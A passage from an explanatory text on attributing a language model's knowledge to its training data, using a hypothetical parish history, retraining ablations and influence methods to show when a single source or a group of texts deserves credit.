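These results would justify naming the parish history as the source of the date. A keyword search for "Marta Lind" would easily find the text, but would show only that it contains the date. The fall from 0.60 to 0.01 shows that the model's ability to give the date depended on that text. Several retraining runs with different random seeds would be needed to rule out chance, and the model should also give the date when the question is reworded.

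No single document deserves the same credit for the reflexive pronoun. Removing any one sentence with a reflexive pronoun has no measurable effect, while removing all of them cuts accuracy to chance. The evidence therefore supports crediting these sentences as a group, perhaps along with similar sentences such as "The boy hurt his knee". A list of the ten most influential sentences would be useful as examples, but presenting them as the source would be misleading.

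A fact, too, sometimes has to be attributed to a group of texts. Suppose a gravestone register and a family tree also give Lind's year of birth. Removing any one of the three texts might lower the probability of the correct year only from 0.60 to 0.55, while removing all three might lower it to 0.01. Naming one of them as the source would be arbitrary, as it would be with the copies of the Lord's Prayer.

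Suppose the model is asked for Lind's native language and answers "Swedish" with a probability of 0.80. If removing every training text that mentions her only lowers the probability to 0.78, the model is mostly predicting the language from her name. This would justify only the corpus-wide explanation that people with such names often speak Swedish, even if the parish history records that she did. An influence method might rank texts about other people called Lind at the top, much as TrackStar did with the wrong Alemayehu, and that ranking could be correct.

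A twin comparison like Speck and Shepard's would need less compute than full retraining. It would start from the last checkpoint before the model was trained on the parish history and run to the end of training. Without such a test, a search result and a high influence score make the parish history a good candidate but don't establish that it was the cause.

Retraining without the parish history leaves all the other biographies in the training data, so the test identifies where the model got "1871" but not where it learned to answer questions about birth dates.
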